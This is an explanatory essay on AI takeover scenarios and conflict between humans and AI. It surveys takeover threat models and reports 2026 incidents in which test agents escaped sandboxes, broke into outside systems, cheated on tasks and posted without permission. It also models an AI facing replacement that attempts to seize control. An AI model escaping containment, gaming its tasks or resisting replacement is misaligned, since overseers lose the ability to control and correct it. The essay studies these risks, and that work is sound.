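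The war that starts all this could be about something unrelated to AI, such as territory, and neither side would have to want or expect an AI takeover. Ordinary diplomacy could therefore lower the risk of a takeover, and the death toll would include people killed in the war as well as in the collapse. Christiano expects a lot of visible destruction and thinks the event might be hard to tell apart from an ordinary conflict, partly because many people would sympathise with the AI systems. Unlike after an ordinary conflict, the survivors would have to live with powerful systems they could not remove. He also describes a version without any catastrophe, in which generals one day give an order and find that it is ignored.

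Readers of the essay objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a collapse. They might police each other, just as the world's leaders could all launch coups on the same day but don't. Others replied that coups can spread without a joint plan, as in early twentieth-century China, where many army commanders became warlords as central authority broke down. The objection is stronger if power is divided among a thousand AI systems, each as powerful as a medium-sized company, because they would struggle to profit from a collapse together. A handful of systems, each as powerful as a state, might manage it.

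Another complaint was that the essay is vague about what makes a failure unrecoverable, such as whether AI systems would need to control the armed forces or only the electricity supply. Each step in the chain is plausible, but the criticism is fair because Christiano offered no way to measure how close society was to the point of no return. He thought it more likely that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, but did not publish probabilities until 2023.

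### Competing companies and a very large AI workforce

Andrew Critch, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), described a failure in which no AI system needs to seek power or deceive anyone. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hand over more decisions move faster and win business from the rest. Automated firms in mining, construction and power supply increasingly trade with each other, until they no longer need human-run companies. Their activity gradually uses up things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

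People notice, but by the time they are certain that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them for basic needs. Fixing the AI inside one firm would not help much, because a less careful competitor would replace that firm. Stopping the process would take an agreement among many companies and governments, and trying to stop it could also start a conflict if one country tried to shut down factories that another relied on.

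Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, addressed a different weakness in the early accounts. Many readers doubted that an AI could become vastly more intelligent than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he argued that AI systems with ordinary human ability could win by numbers. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just finished training can use the same computers to run a great many copies:

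number of copies for one year = (computing power used for training) ÷ (computing power to run one copy for a year)

Karnofsky assumed that the first AI able to do any remote worker's job would arrive around 2036. Using cost figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he estimated that several hundred million copies of it could run. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers.

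The number depends heavily on cost estimates that nobody could check in 2022. To act as an army, the copies would have to share a goal that conflicts with human interests and cooperate in pursuing it, which Karnofsky assumed for the sake of argument. They would also need computers that people could not switch off. He thought they could get these by bribing, threatening or persuading people to help them, and that they could eventually hold territory that governments hesitated to attack.

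This leaves much more room for a war than Bostrom's scenario does. There are humans on both sides, and governments may spend months deciding whether to bomb a site whose purpose is unclear. Karnofsky expected some warning signs but compared the situation to a civil war, in which people can go from "not fighting" to "fighting" very quickly once they think they can win. He was less worried about AI causing unemployment and unrest, because civilisation survived two world wars without coming close to collapse. That suggests unrest alone would not end civilisation, but many people could still die without a collapse, as they did in the world wars.

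### How long people would have to respond

These accounts differ most in how much time passes between when people can see the danger and when they can no longer do anything about it. Few specify this time, so the times in the table are rough inferences from the stories.

| Account | What people see beforehand | What ends their ability to respond | Time for conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Bostrom | Almost nothing, because the AI hides its aims | One system gains a decisive lead | Hours or days, if any |
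| Christiano, on measurement | Good figures and a vague sense that something is wrong | AI-run institutions outmanoeuvre human judgement | Years, but with little agreement on what to oppose |
| Christiano, on influence-seeking | Small failures, which people fix | A crisis makes many systems fail together | Years of minor incidents, then perhaps days |
| Critch | Growing dependence on automated companies | The companies become too well defended and too necessary | Years |
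| Karnofsky | Scattered incidents | AI systems gain secure bases, weapons and allies | Months or years, with a fast final turn |

A slower takeover gives people more time to find faults, pass laws and turn systems off, but also more time to fight each other. Much of the case for optimism about slow takeovers depends on the claim that people will notice small failures and correct them.

### The escaped agents of 2026

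An incident in the summer of 2026 tested that claim. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment meant to keep them off the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The models were trying to cheat on tasks they could not solve in a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

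OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of the problem by late May, when an internal team saw agents using the internet and communicating with each other without permission. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. In early July another team repaired a system affected by a related problem but did not understand the wider implications, and the tests resumed. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems within days. OpenAI began to stop the tests only on 19 July, about seven weeks after the first observation.

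Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an even longer delay. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The earliest case dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic mainly blames a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the environment connected to the internet although the models' instructions called it a closed simulation. One older model continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Axios reports that Meta disclosed similar incidents.

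Outsiders uncovered at least one episode. In September, researchers reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

People noticed these failures, but late and partly by luck. The companies also made corrections. OpenAI paused some training, put its largest planned training run on hold and extended its monitoring to more tests. It found that the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, which is enough time to stop a test but not for a government to agree on a response.

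The incidents count against the strictest version of the sudden-takeover story, in which the first visible sign comes too late. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives a reason to expect more such signs, which is that developers replace models often, so a system that expects to lose its goals in the next update might make a clumsy attempt at power instead of waiting. But neither company's agents were trying to take over anything, and Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Catching agents that cheat on a test and leave thousands of messages behind is also weak evidence that people would catch a more capable system that hid carefully.

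The incidents fit Christiano's account of measurement better than his account of influence-seeking. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, because the score recorded whether they succeeded and not how. As for influence-seeking, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access that might be useful to the group, but others refused to take part. The agents were also fairly easy to stop, since no hospital or army depended on them. In Christiano's scenario, people rely on the faulty systems for essential services, so pausing them could kill people.

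Governments moved more slowly. In October the European Commission asked both companies for information, and Henna Virkkunen, one of its executive vice-presidents, disclosed the requests at a summit in Dublin. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported them on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays that report, adds that the Commission's AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. That would be about five months after OpenAI disclosed an intrusion that had taken a few days.

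The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales, but the EU's AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether that exemption covers a model that escapes during testing. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that there may never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response. It is too early to say whether the 2026 escapes will lead to one, because the investigations have not begun. If the exemption does apply, catching the next escape will be mainly up to the companies, which were slow to catch the ones in 2026.

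## 2024: Why humans and AI systems might fight instead of bargaining

Most takeover stories written up to 2022 assume that AI systems would act against people once their goals conflicted with people's and they had a good chance of winning. But even the winner of a war suffers losses, and most disputes between states end in a deal. If people and AI systems could both do better by dividing up what they want than by fighting, even a misaligned AI might have no reason to attack. In 2024 the philosopher Simon Goldstein asked what could prevent such a deal, using a model that political scientists had developed to explain why states go to war.

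### The bargaining model of war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why two states would ever fight if both knew that war was costly. In one of his examples, two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. They can also fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. A fight is worth $30 to each person (half of $100, minus $20). Any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting, so they could agree on $50 each, or on $69 and $31.

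The general version works the same way. Suppose the prize is worth 1, side A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the two sides a and b. A expects to get p − a from a war, so it will accept any larger share. B expects 1 − p − b, so it will accept any deal that leaves A with less than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer a deal to war whenever

p − a < A's share < p + b

This range is as wide as the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so it exists however uneven the odds are. If A has a 90 percent chance of winning and each side would lose the equivalent of 5 percent of the prize by fighting, both would prefer any deal that gives A between 85 and 95 percent to a war. Conflicting goals alone therefore can't explain a war.

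Fearon found two explanations that work even when both sides are rational. One is that the two sides disagree about their odds of winning. If both people in the $100 example are sure they would win, each expects $80 from a fight, and no split gives both of them $80. If A puts its own chance of winning at p and B puts its own at r, no deal is possible once p + r is greater than 1 + a + b. The two sides can't settle the disagreement just by talking, because both have a reason to exaggerate their strength and so neither can take the other's word for it.

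The other explanation is a commitment problem, in which two sides cannot make a lasting deal because one of them will later be strong enough to break it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that several apparently different causes of war work this way. In each, a large, rapid shift in power can lead to war even if both sides know everything about each other.

### How a shift in power removes the deal

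Many historians and political scientists had argued that a declining power might attack a rising one before it was too late. Fearon objected that an expected shift in power doesn't by itself make this rational. The rising side doesn't want a war while it is weak, so it could offer the declining side generous terms, though these may not be enough to prevent an attack.

Suppose A and B divide one prize today, worth 1, and another later, which counts w times as much. A's chance of winning a war is p1 today and will rise to p2. A war today settles who gets both prizes, and B suffers the loss b once. If there is no war today, A will set the terms later.

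If B attacks today, it has a chance of 1 − p1 of winning both prizes, so it expects

(1 − p1)(1 + w) − b

If B waits, the most A can give it today is the whole prize, worth 1. Later, A will offer B only just enough to prevent a war, which is 1 − p2 − b. In total, B gets at most

1 + w(1 − p2 − b)

B attacks if the first amount is larger than the second. After cancelling the terms that appear in both, this means

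w(p2 − p1) > p1 + (1 − w)b

The left side is what B loses because A grows stronger. On the right, p1 is the most A can add today to what B could expect to win by force. The last term is small because waiting only delays B's loss from the cost of war. Even if B doesn't fight now, A will later push it down to what it could get by fighting, minus that cost.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers, in which w = 0.9, b = 0.2 and p1 = 0.1:

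| | A's chance rises to 0.8 | A's chance rises to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| What B expects if it attacks today | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| The most B can get by waiting | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| w(p2 − p1) | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| p1 + (1 − w)b | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Result | B attacks | Peace |

With these numbers, B attacks if it expects A's chance to rise above about 23 percent, even if A would still be weaker than B.

Both sides would do better to avoid the war in the first column. If B got 80 percent of each prize, it would have 1.52, slightly more than it expects from attacking. A would have 0.38, twice what it could expect to win in a war today, even before subtracting its losses from the fighting. But once A's chance of winning had risen to 0.8, B would expect to gain nothing from a war, and A could demand the entire second prize. B knows this, so it can't rely on A's promise to give it 80 percent of that prize.

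The peace in the second column is fragile. B is indifferent between attacking and waiting if it values both prizes equally (w = 1), and it attacks if it values the later one more. Both sides have a reason to value the later prize more when the dispute is about who will run the world for the next century.

### Disagreement about who would win

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with human ones, can anticipate what an opponent will do, and have roughly human-level power. The paper, published in *AI and Society* in July 2025, gives three reasons why deals between such systems and people might fail: information failures, power shifts and missing focal points.

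An information failure occurs when the two sides disagree about their odds of winning. A government can estimate another country's strength by counting its tanks and studying its last war, but it can't learn much about AI systems this way. Developers measure AI ability with tests such as multiple-choice exams, and nobody knows how to convert a test score into a chance of winning a war. Humans and AI have never fought a war, and such a war might be fought mostly over networks and data. Germs and poison gas have no effect on software. Even the engineers who train a system have little insight into how it will pursue its goals. The system may also behave differently outside its tests, and it can make decisions far faster than any general.

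Goldstein also gives reasons why the two sides' estimates would differ, because uncertainty doesn't cause a war if both sides are uncertain in the same way. AI systems may analyse evidence differently from people. Many people doubt that AI could ever be more than an obedient tool, and people who feel certain of winning have no reason to negotiate. Both sides may also bluff, which is easier when so little is known about AI abilities.

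These reasons show that estimates could differ, but the difference prevents a deal only when both sides are too optimistic. If people are too frightened of AI, or an AI system underestimates itself, a deal becomes easier. Human overconfidence may also be less common than in 2024, since the heads of leading AI companies now warn publicly that people could lose control. Powell adds that disagreement about the odds is a poor explanation for long wars, because after a few years of fighting each side usually knows what the other can do.

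### Power that keeps growing

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power from people to AI systems. First, AI models improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power. Second, some abilities appear suddenly, so a model can do a task its predecessor could not. Third, AI systems can help build better AI systems, which could make progress accelerate. This third reason has become stronger since he wrote, because AI now does more of that work.

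Sudden growth in one side's power is more dangerous than gradual growth. Goldstein cites later work in which Fearon found that rational sides may be able to keep adjusting a deal if power shifts smoothly. A fast shift also gives the declining side less time to find allies, build up its strength or reach an understanding with its rival. Some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 partly because it expected Russia to grow stronger.

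Some deals would themselves shift power. If people and AI systems negotiated over an off-switch, AI systems that accepted one would lose the means to enforce the rest of the agreement, and people who gave one up would have the same problem. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over AI systems' right to improve themselves either, because allowing limited self-improvement would still allow a limited shift in power. But under the attack condition, a small shift need not cause a war. In the illustration, B tolerated a rise from 10 to 20 percent. The harder problem is making sure that AI systems don't improve themselves beyond the agreed limit.

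### Why a growing AI would wait, and one facing replacement might not

The side that expects to grow stronger has good reason to avoid an early war. In the first column of the table, A would rather give up the whole prize today than fight, because it can take all of it later. The model therefore supports Bostrom's view that an AI that expects to grow stronger would hide its aims at first. The exception is a rising side that expects an attack and strikes first to prevent it.

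Humanity would therefore be the declining side in such a conflict, and on this model people have the stronger motive to start the war. De Garis's Terrans reasoned in the same way. During the transition, governments could endanger their own people by trying to stop AI in time, for example by attacking data centres inside a city.

However, an individual AI system may not expect to grow more powerful, because its developer may soon replace it with a successor that has different goals. Goldstein discusses off-switches but not replacement, though the model also applies to replacement if the AI system is treated as the declining side.

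Suppose a system has a 5 percent chance of seizing control now and no chance after its replacement. In theory people could keep the peace by giving it the whole prize today, but no developer would do that. If it gets nothing by waiting, then with w = 0.9 an attempt is worth

0.05 × 1.9 − cost = 0.095 − cost

So the system would try if it stood to lose less than 0.095 by failing, and a system that faces deletion anyway may have very little to lose. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, makes the related argument that an AI might deliberately try to eliminate people because it saw them as a threat to its existence. He thinks earlier writers neglected this possibility because they focused on AI systems that carry out their assigned goals in unexpected ways.

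Such an attempt would fail 19 times out of 20, but even a failed attempt could kill people. A system would make the attempt only if its goals concerned what happens after its replacement and it didn't expect its successor to share them.

### Why a war might have no limits

Goldstein's third cause concerns how far a war would spread. Most wars are less destructive than the two sides could make them. The sides may spare cities, avoid nuclear weapons or confine the fighting to one region, often without a written agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling explained this with focal points, which are obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to recognise. A coastline is a good focal point because an army that crosses the water has clearly broken the arrangement.

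Goldstein represents the choice as a game. Each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Both sides do best when both hold back, but with these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

Between human armies, shared customs and the fear of retaliation can push that expectation above 50 percent. Each side has civilians, cities and prisoners that the other could harm. AI systems may have none of these, so people would have little to offer them in return for sparing human civilians. If any AI system could take part in the fighting, soldiers and civilians would not be clearly distinct. The computers that run AI systems may be in human cities, so people might be unable to attack them without killing other people. Distance would also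 offer less protection than in human wars, where armies weaken as they move away from home.

The lack of symmetry doesn't necessarily make people the target. AI systems that still need human workers have a reason to spare them, as AI Impacts argued. People likewise have a reason to spare the data centres that run their banks and hospitals. This mutual dependence could limit a war even without a shared custom, although AI systems would need people less as robots took over more of the work.

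### Where the model fits badly

Goldstein restricts his argument to a broad middle range of AI power. Systems much weaker than people would pose little threat, and he compares a war against much stronger systems to people stepping on anthills, where the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. In Fearon's formula, a deal can leave B with at most 1 − p + a, where p is A's chance of winning and a is A's loss from war as a share of the prize. If p is 99 percent and a is 0.001, B can get at most 1.1 percent of the prize. A deal would still be possible, but it might be nearly as bad for people as losing.

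The model therefore applies to a period that could be short. In the fast takeovers that Yudkowsky and Bostrom described, an AI might pass through the middle range in days, or hide until it had done so. The model also assumes that neither side likes gambling, which Fearon thought was reasonable for leaders who want to keep their territory and power. Nobody knows whether this would be true of an AI system. An AI that needed nearly all of the world's resources to achieve its goal might refuse a guaranteed half and take a small chance of getting everything.

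Another objection is that AI systems are not one party. A deal with one company's model doesn't bind a rival company's model, and different systems might want different things. *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* accepts that it is hard to predict whether AI systems would try to take control if they do not act as a unified agent. Goldstein replies that they could learn to act together in stages. They might begin by going on strike at companies that use their labour, then pool money for research, make group decisions by vote and set up forces to protect each other. They also would not need a government to fight a war, because loosely organised AI systems could fight as guerrillas inside a weak state.

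The agents that escaped in 2026 provide some evidence for both sides, since some of OpenAI's worked for their group and others refused. But disunity among AI systems would not necessarily make war less likely. Powell describes how shifts in power between factions within a state can lead to fighting that would not happen if each state acted as a single party. People are also divided, and Goldstein notes that leaders might blame AI systems for unemployment and start a war as a distraction. Some scholars think Argentina's rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 to distract from problems at home.

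Neither side could easily check the other's promises, either. An inspector can count missiles, but an AI system could falsely promise not to improve itself or keep hidden copies, and researchers can't yet read its intentions reliably. The system would have just as much reason to doubt its developer, who could retrain or delete it after it had given up its means of resistance. This problem makes Goldstein's forecast of war more convincing, but his remedies harder to carry out.

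### Measurement, territory, trade and votes

Goldstein recommends reducing information failures through better tests of AI capabilities, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes some useful figures, including how much AI research is done by AI systems and how well people oversee the actions of AI agents. Both figures would make large surprises less likely, though neither measures the odds in a war.

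More information doesn't always lead to peace. In the 1930s, British leaders made concessions to Germany while they were unsure how much Hitler wanted. As Powell points out, war became more likely when they learned that he wanted more than they were willing to give. Better research into an AI system's goals could have the same effect if it showed that no acceptable deal would satisfy the system. People would still be better off learning this early, but they might respond with an attack.

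Goldstein suggests creating focal points by separating military from civilian AI systems and publishing a "price list" that matches each human city to a computing centre. He also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that a war might stay within its borders. This would work only if AI systems valued the territory and could not copy themselves elsewhere. The proposal also conflicts with his point about deals that shift power, because a secure base would improve the AI systems' chances in a later war.

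Trade would give both sides more to lose from war. Goldstein proposes letting AI systems own property and make contracts, an idea he developed with the legal scholar Peter Salib in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). An AI system that benefits from trade and can keep what it earns has less reason to overturn the existing order. If it expects to be replaced, it could prefer even a modest guaranteed benefit to a 5 percent chance of control.

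But trade may not remove the motive for a preventive attack. In the first column of the table, raising B's cost of war from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the value of attacking from 1.51 to 1.21, which is still more than the 1.00 that B gets by waiting. The cost would have to exceed 0.71 for B to prefer waiting. Property could also make AI systems more powerful, as in Astral Codex Ten's story of a legal takeover. And the rights depend on both sides continuing to respect the courts, so they don't solve the problem of one side becoming able to ignore them.

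Goldstein's most ambitious proposal is to let AI systems take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own. He relies on the finding that democracies almost never go to war with one another. That finding comes from states whose human voters can die in a war and must pay for it, so it is weak evidence about AI voters that can restore themselves from a backup.

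Citizenship could still help if it gave AI systems a way to pursue their goals without force and made them loyal to different countries. But because software can be copied, anyone with enough computers could win an election if every copy had a vote. If all copies shared one vote, that vote might be worth too little to matter to them. Giving AI systems the vote would also transfer power to them, which people might find hard to reverse. Many people would probably oppose it, so a proposal meant to prevent conflict between humans and AI could start one between supporters and opponents of AI rule. Property rights are the safer experiment, since a legislature could begin with small amounts and stop if the results were bad.

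### Caps on capability

To address power shifts, Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and restricting the use of AI to improve AI. If a cap kept p2 close enough to p1, both sides would have less reason to fear the future. In late 2026 two leading companies began to discuss caps in public, mainly to keep control of their own systems rather than to help people bargain with them.

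OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory could responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In November he proposed common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He suggested basing them partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as unsure of the next word as someone choosing between eight equally likely words, so lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity is called pretraining loss. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although he said this gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As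 Measure of Intelligence*).

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle of limiting capability, but it is a fair description of a proposal that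 doesn't give a number for the limit.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, one of the power shifts that worry Goldstein. But he gave three reasons why pretraining loss is a poor basis for a limit.

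First, loss doesn't measure what models learn afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and are rewarded for good results. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. A cap on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

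Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. His third is that a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These extra measures are closer to what the bargaining model requires, because the ability to evade monitoring affects whether anyone can check an AI system's promises, and the speed of AI research affects how large the next power shift will be.

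A cap could also cause a sudden shift in power later. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the cap prevented them from using. If someone stole those methods, or a company broke the cap, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without the cap. On Powell's account, a large and rapid shift of this kind makes war more likely. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic has a similar concern about how companies would use the extra time.

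Larsen and colleagues still support the cap because the benefit of extra time may outweigh the harm from the later jump, and governments or companies might lift the limit gradually or never. They would also prefer to restrict research into better training methods. They want competent outside auditors because a company could fake a terrible score by training a model never to use the letter Z. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators about as much access as its internal risk teams have. Every other leading developer would have to accept similar inspections, including developers in countries that regard each other as military rivals.

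## 2025 and 2026: Whether states would attack each other's AI projects

A government that cannot check a rival's promises about AI can instead wreck the rival's project before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) argued that major powers would do this, and that the threat of it could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data, at the time. Several RAND researchers thought the threat of such attacks could start a war.

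### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. It starts from the fear that a state with the only superintelligence could disarm its rivals. The rivals face a commitment problem because they can't rely on that state's promise not to. They are also in danger if the state loses control of its AI, so they have a reason to stop the project whether or not its developers can control the AI.

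A worried state would begin by spying on its rival, then secretly degrade the rival's training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on its data centres or their power supply. Physical strikes on data centres would be among the most extreme measures. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make this order of escalation known in advance, so that a rival would treat a minor act of sabotage as a warning and not as the start of a war.

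The threat is meant to keep the peace by giving a government that expects rivals to ruin any attempt to get far ahead less reason to try and more reason to negotiate. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that AI projects are easy to disrupt. The data centres cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few fragile links. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to let rivals inspect these projects and not to take drastic steps to protect them from sabotage. In time, inspections could replace much of the spying and sabotage.

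The forecast that states will sabotage each other's AI projects is separate from the recommendation that they should organise the threat of sabotage so that it stays stable. A person could accept the forecast and still think the recommendation makes things worse.

### What would trigger an attack

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argues that MAIM has no trigger as obvious as the one in nuclear deterrence, where everyone can tell when a weapon has gone off. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* says deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line, and concludes that the current proposal does not meet the conditions for stability. A country could also expand its computing power in many small steps, none of them big enough to justify an attack.

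Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the original paper did propose a red line, which is AI systems doing AI research with full autonomy instead of assisting human researchers, as they do today. They call this an "intelligence recursion." They also deny that a red line has to be exact. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would lead to nuclear retaliation, and no rival has tested where that limit is.

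Vagueness works less well for AI research than for a power grid. Everyone notices a blackout, but AI's shift from assisting researchers to replacing them happens gradually inside a company, so nobody could say exactly when it occurred. OpenAI's agents already complete some research tasks without help.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects that even a precise line is useless if governments can't see when a rival crosses it. A government might underestimate its rival and act too late, or overestimate it and attack a project that was no threat. Another critic, David Abecassis, suggested that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under most projections it would take months to years. They agree that poor visibility makes a mistaken attack more likely, but they blame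 the race, not their proposal, which includes inspections.

That answer is fair but incomplete. Governments would spy on each other's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them even if nobody had invented MAIM. But the inspections would have to be in place before the crisis, and a government that had announced its readiness to attack might find it harder to get permission to inspect.

### Whether the threat would stop anyone

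Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised a simpler problem. A state facing the threat can stop its project or continue and risk losing it. If stopping is as bad as losing the project, the state may as well race.

Suppose winning the race is worth V to a state, rivals have a probability s of wrecking the project, and an attack would cause additional damage D. Racing is then worth

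(1 − s)V − sD

If holding back is worth C, the threat works only when C is larger than the value of racing. In the RAND researchers' version, both C and D are zero, so racing is better as long as there is any chance of success. With invented values of V = 100, s = 0.8 and D = 10, racing is worth 20 − 8 = 12. A state would hold back only if doing so were worth more than 12, which it might be if the state kept its existing AI systems and its rival slowed down too. The threat therefore needs to come with an attractive alternative to racing, such as the agreements Hendrycks and Khoja propose, which both sides can verify. They also argue that the threat is useful against a state determined to race, because protecting a project is expensive and slows it down.

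The value of s is also in dispute. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Developers could also spread training over many sites. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, answers that computing is still very centralised, and that dispersing it would take time in which a rival might catch up. A saboteur might not need to destroy anything, because claiming to have tampered with a model could make its owner afraid to use it in weapons. Mazarr and Delaney could both be right, at different times. A few large sites are vulnerable now, which gives a frightened government a reason to attack before its rival disperses them.

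Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Neither side in the Cold War could gain by striking first, but MAIM requires each side to be able to strike first at all times, while both watch for a danger that neither can define. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works by pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, so the comparison shows little about what would happen between the United States and China.

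Delaney tried to put numbers on the whole argument, with the United States in the lead and China as the attacker:

- 70 percent that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence
- 60 percent that, if so, China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack
- 60 percent that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war

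Multiplying these gives about 25 percent, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But the second step already includes the delay, so these figures imply a 42 percent chance of a delay. The 17-point difference matters most for transition risk, because it covers cases in which China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. Many of those cases could stop well short of a world war. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but Delaney finds the strategy plausible and still sees a considerable chance of it going wrong.

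### When leaders would be tempted to attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) uses research on earlier preventive wars to examine whether states would attack each other's AI projects. It covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. The table applies the four variables in its framework to AI.

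| Variable | An attack is more tempting if | An attack is less tempting if |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | AGI quickly brings explosive growth and a decisive, lasting military lead | AI spreads slowly through the economy and armed forces, so others can catch up |
| How well an attack would work | The project depends on a few vulnerable sites | Data centres are dispersed, hardened and have backups |
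| What an attack would cost | Leaders think they can keep the conflict limited | They expect it to grow into a general war |
| Whether conflict seems inevitable | They expect the stronger rival to attack them or make extreme demands | They think they could live with a stronger rival |

Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They write that leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they expected to end up at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction and believed that force could prevent this without a general war (quoted in Clark 2025, *Import AI 430*). Few leaders are likely to believe all of that at once, because a government frightened enough to attack a nuclear power will usually also fear the response.

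The two researchers also conclude, in both the original paper and the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This is surprising because MAIM is mostly about a state that has fallen behind. But a state without AGI has to risk war based on a forecast of what the technology could do. A state that already has AGI knows what it can do, may have new weapons that make an attack easier, and can see that its advantage is about to disappear. In the bargaining model, it is the declining side even though it is ahead. The danger of an attack would therefore continue after the first country had built AGI.

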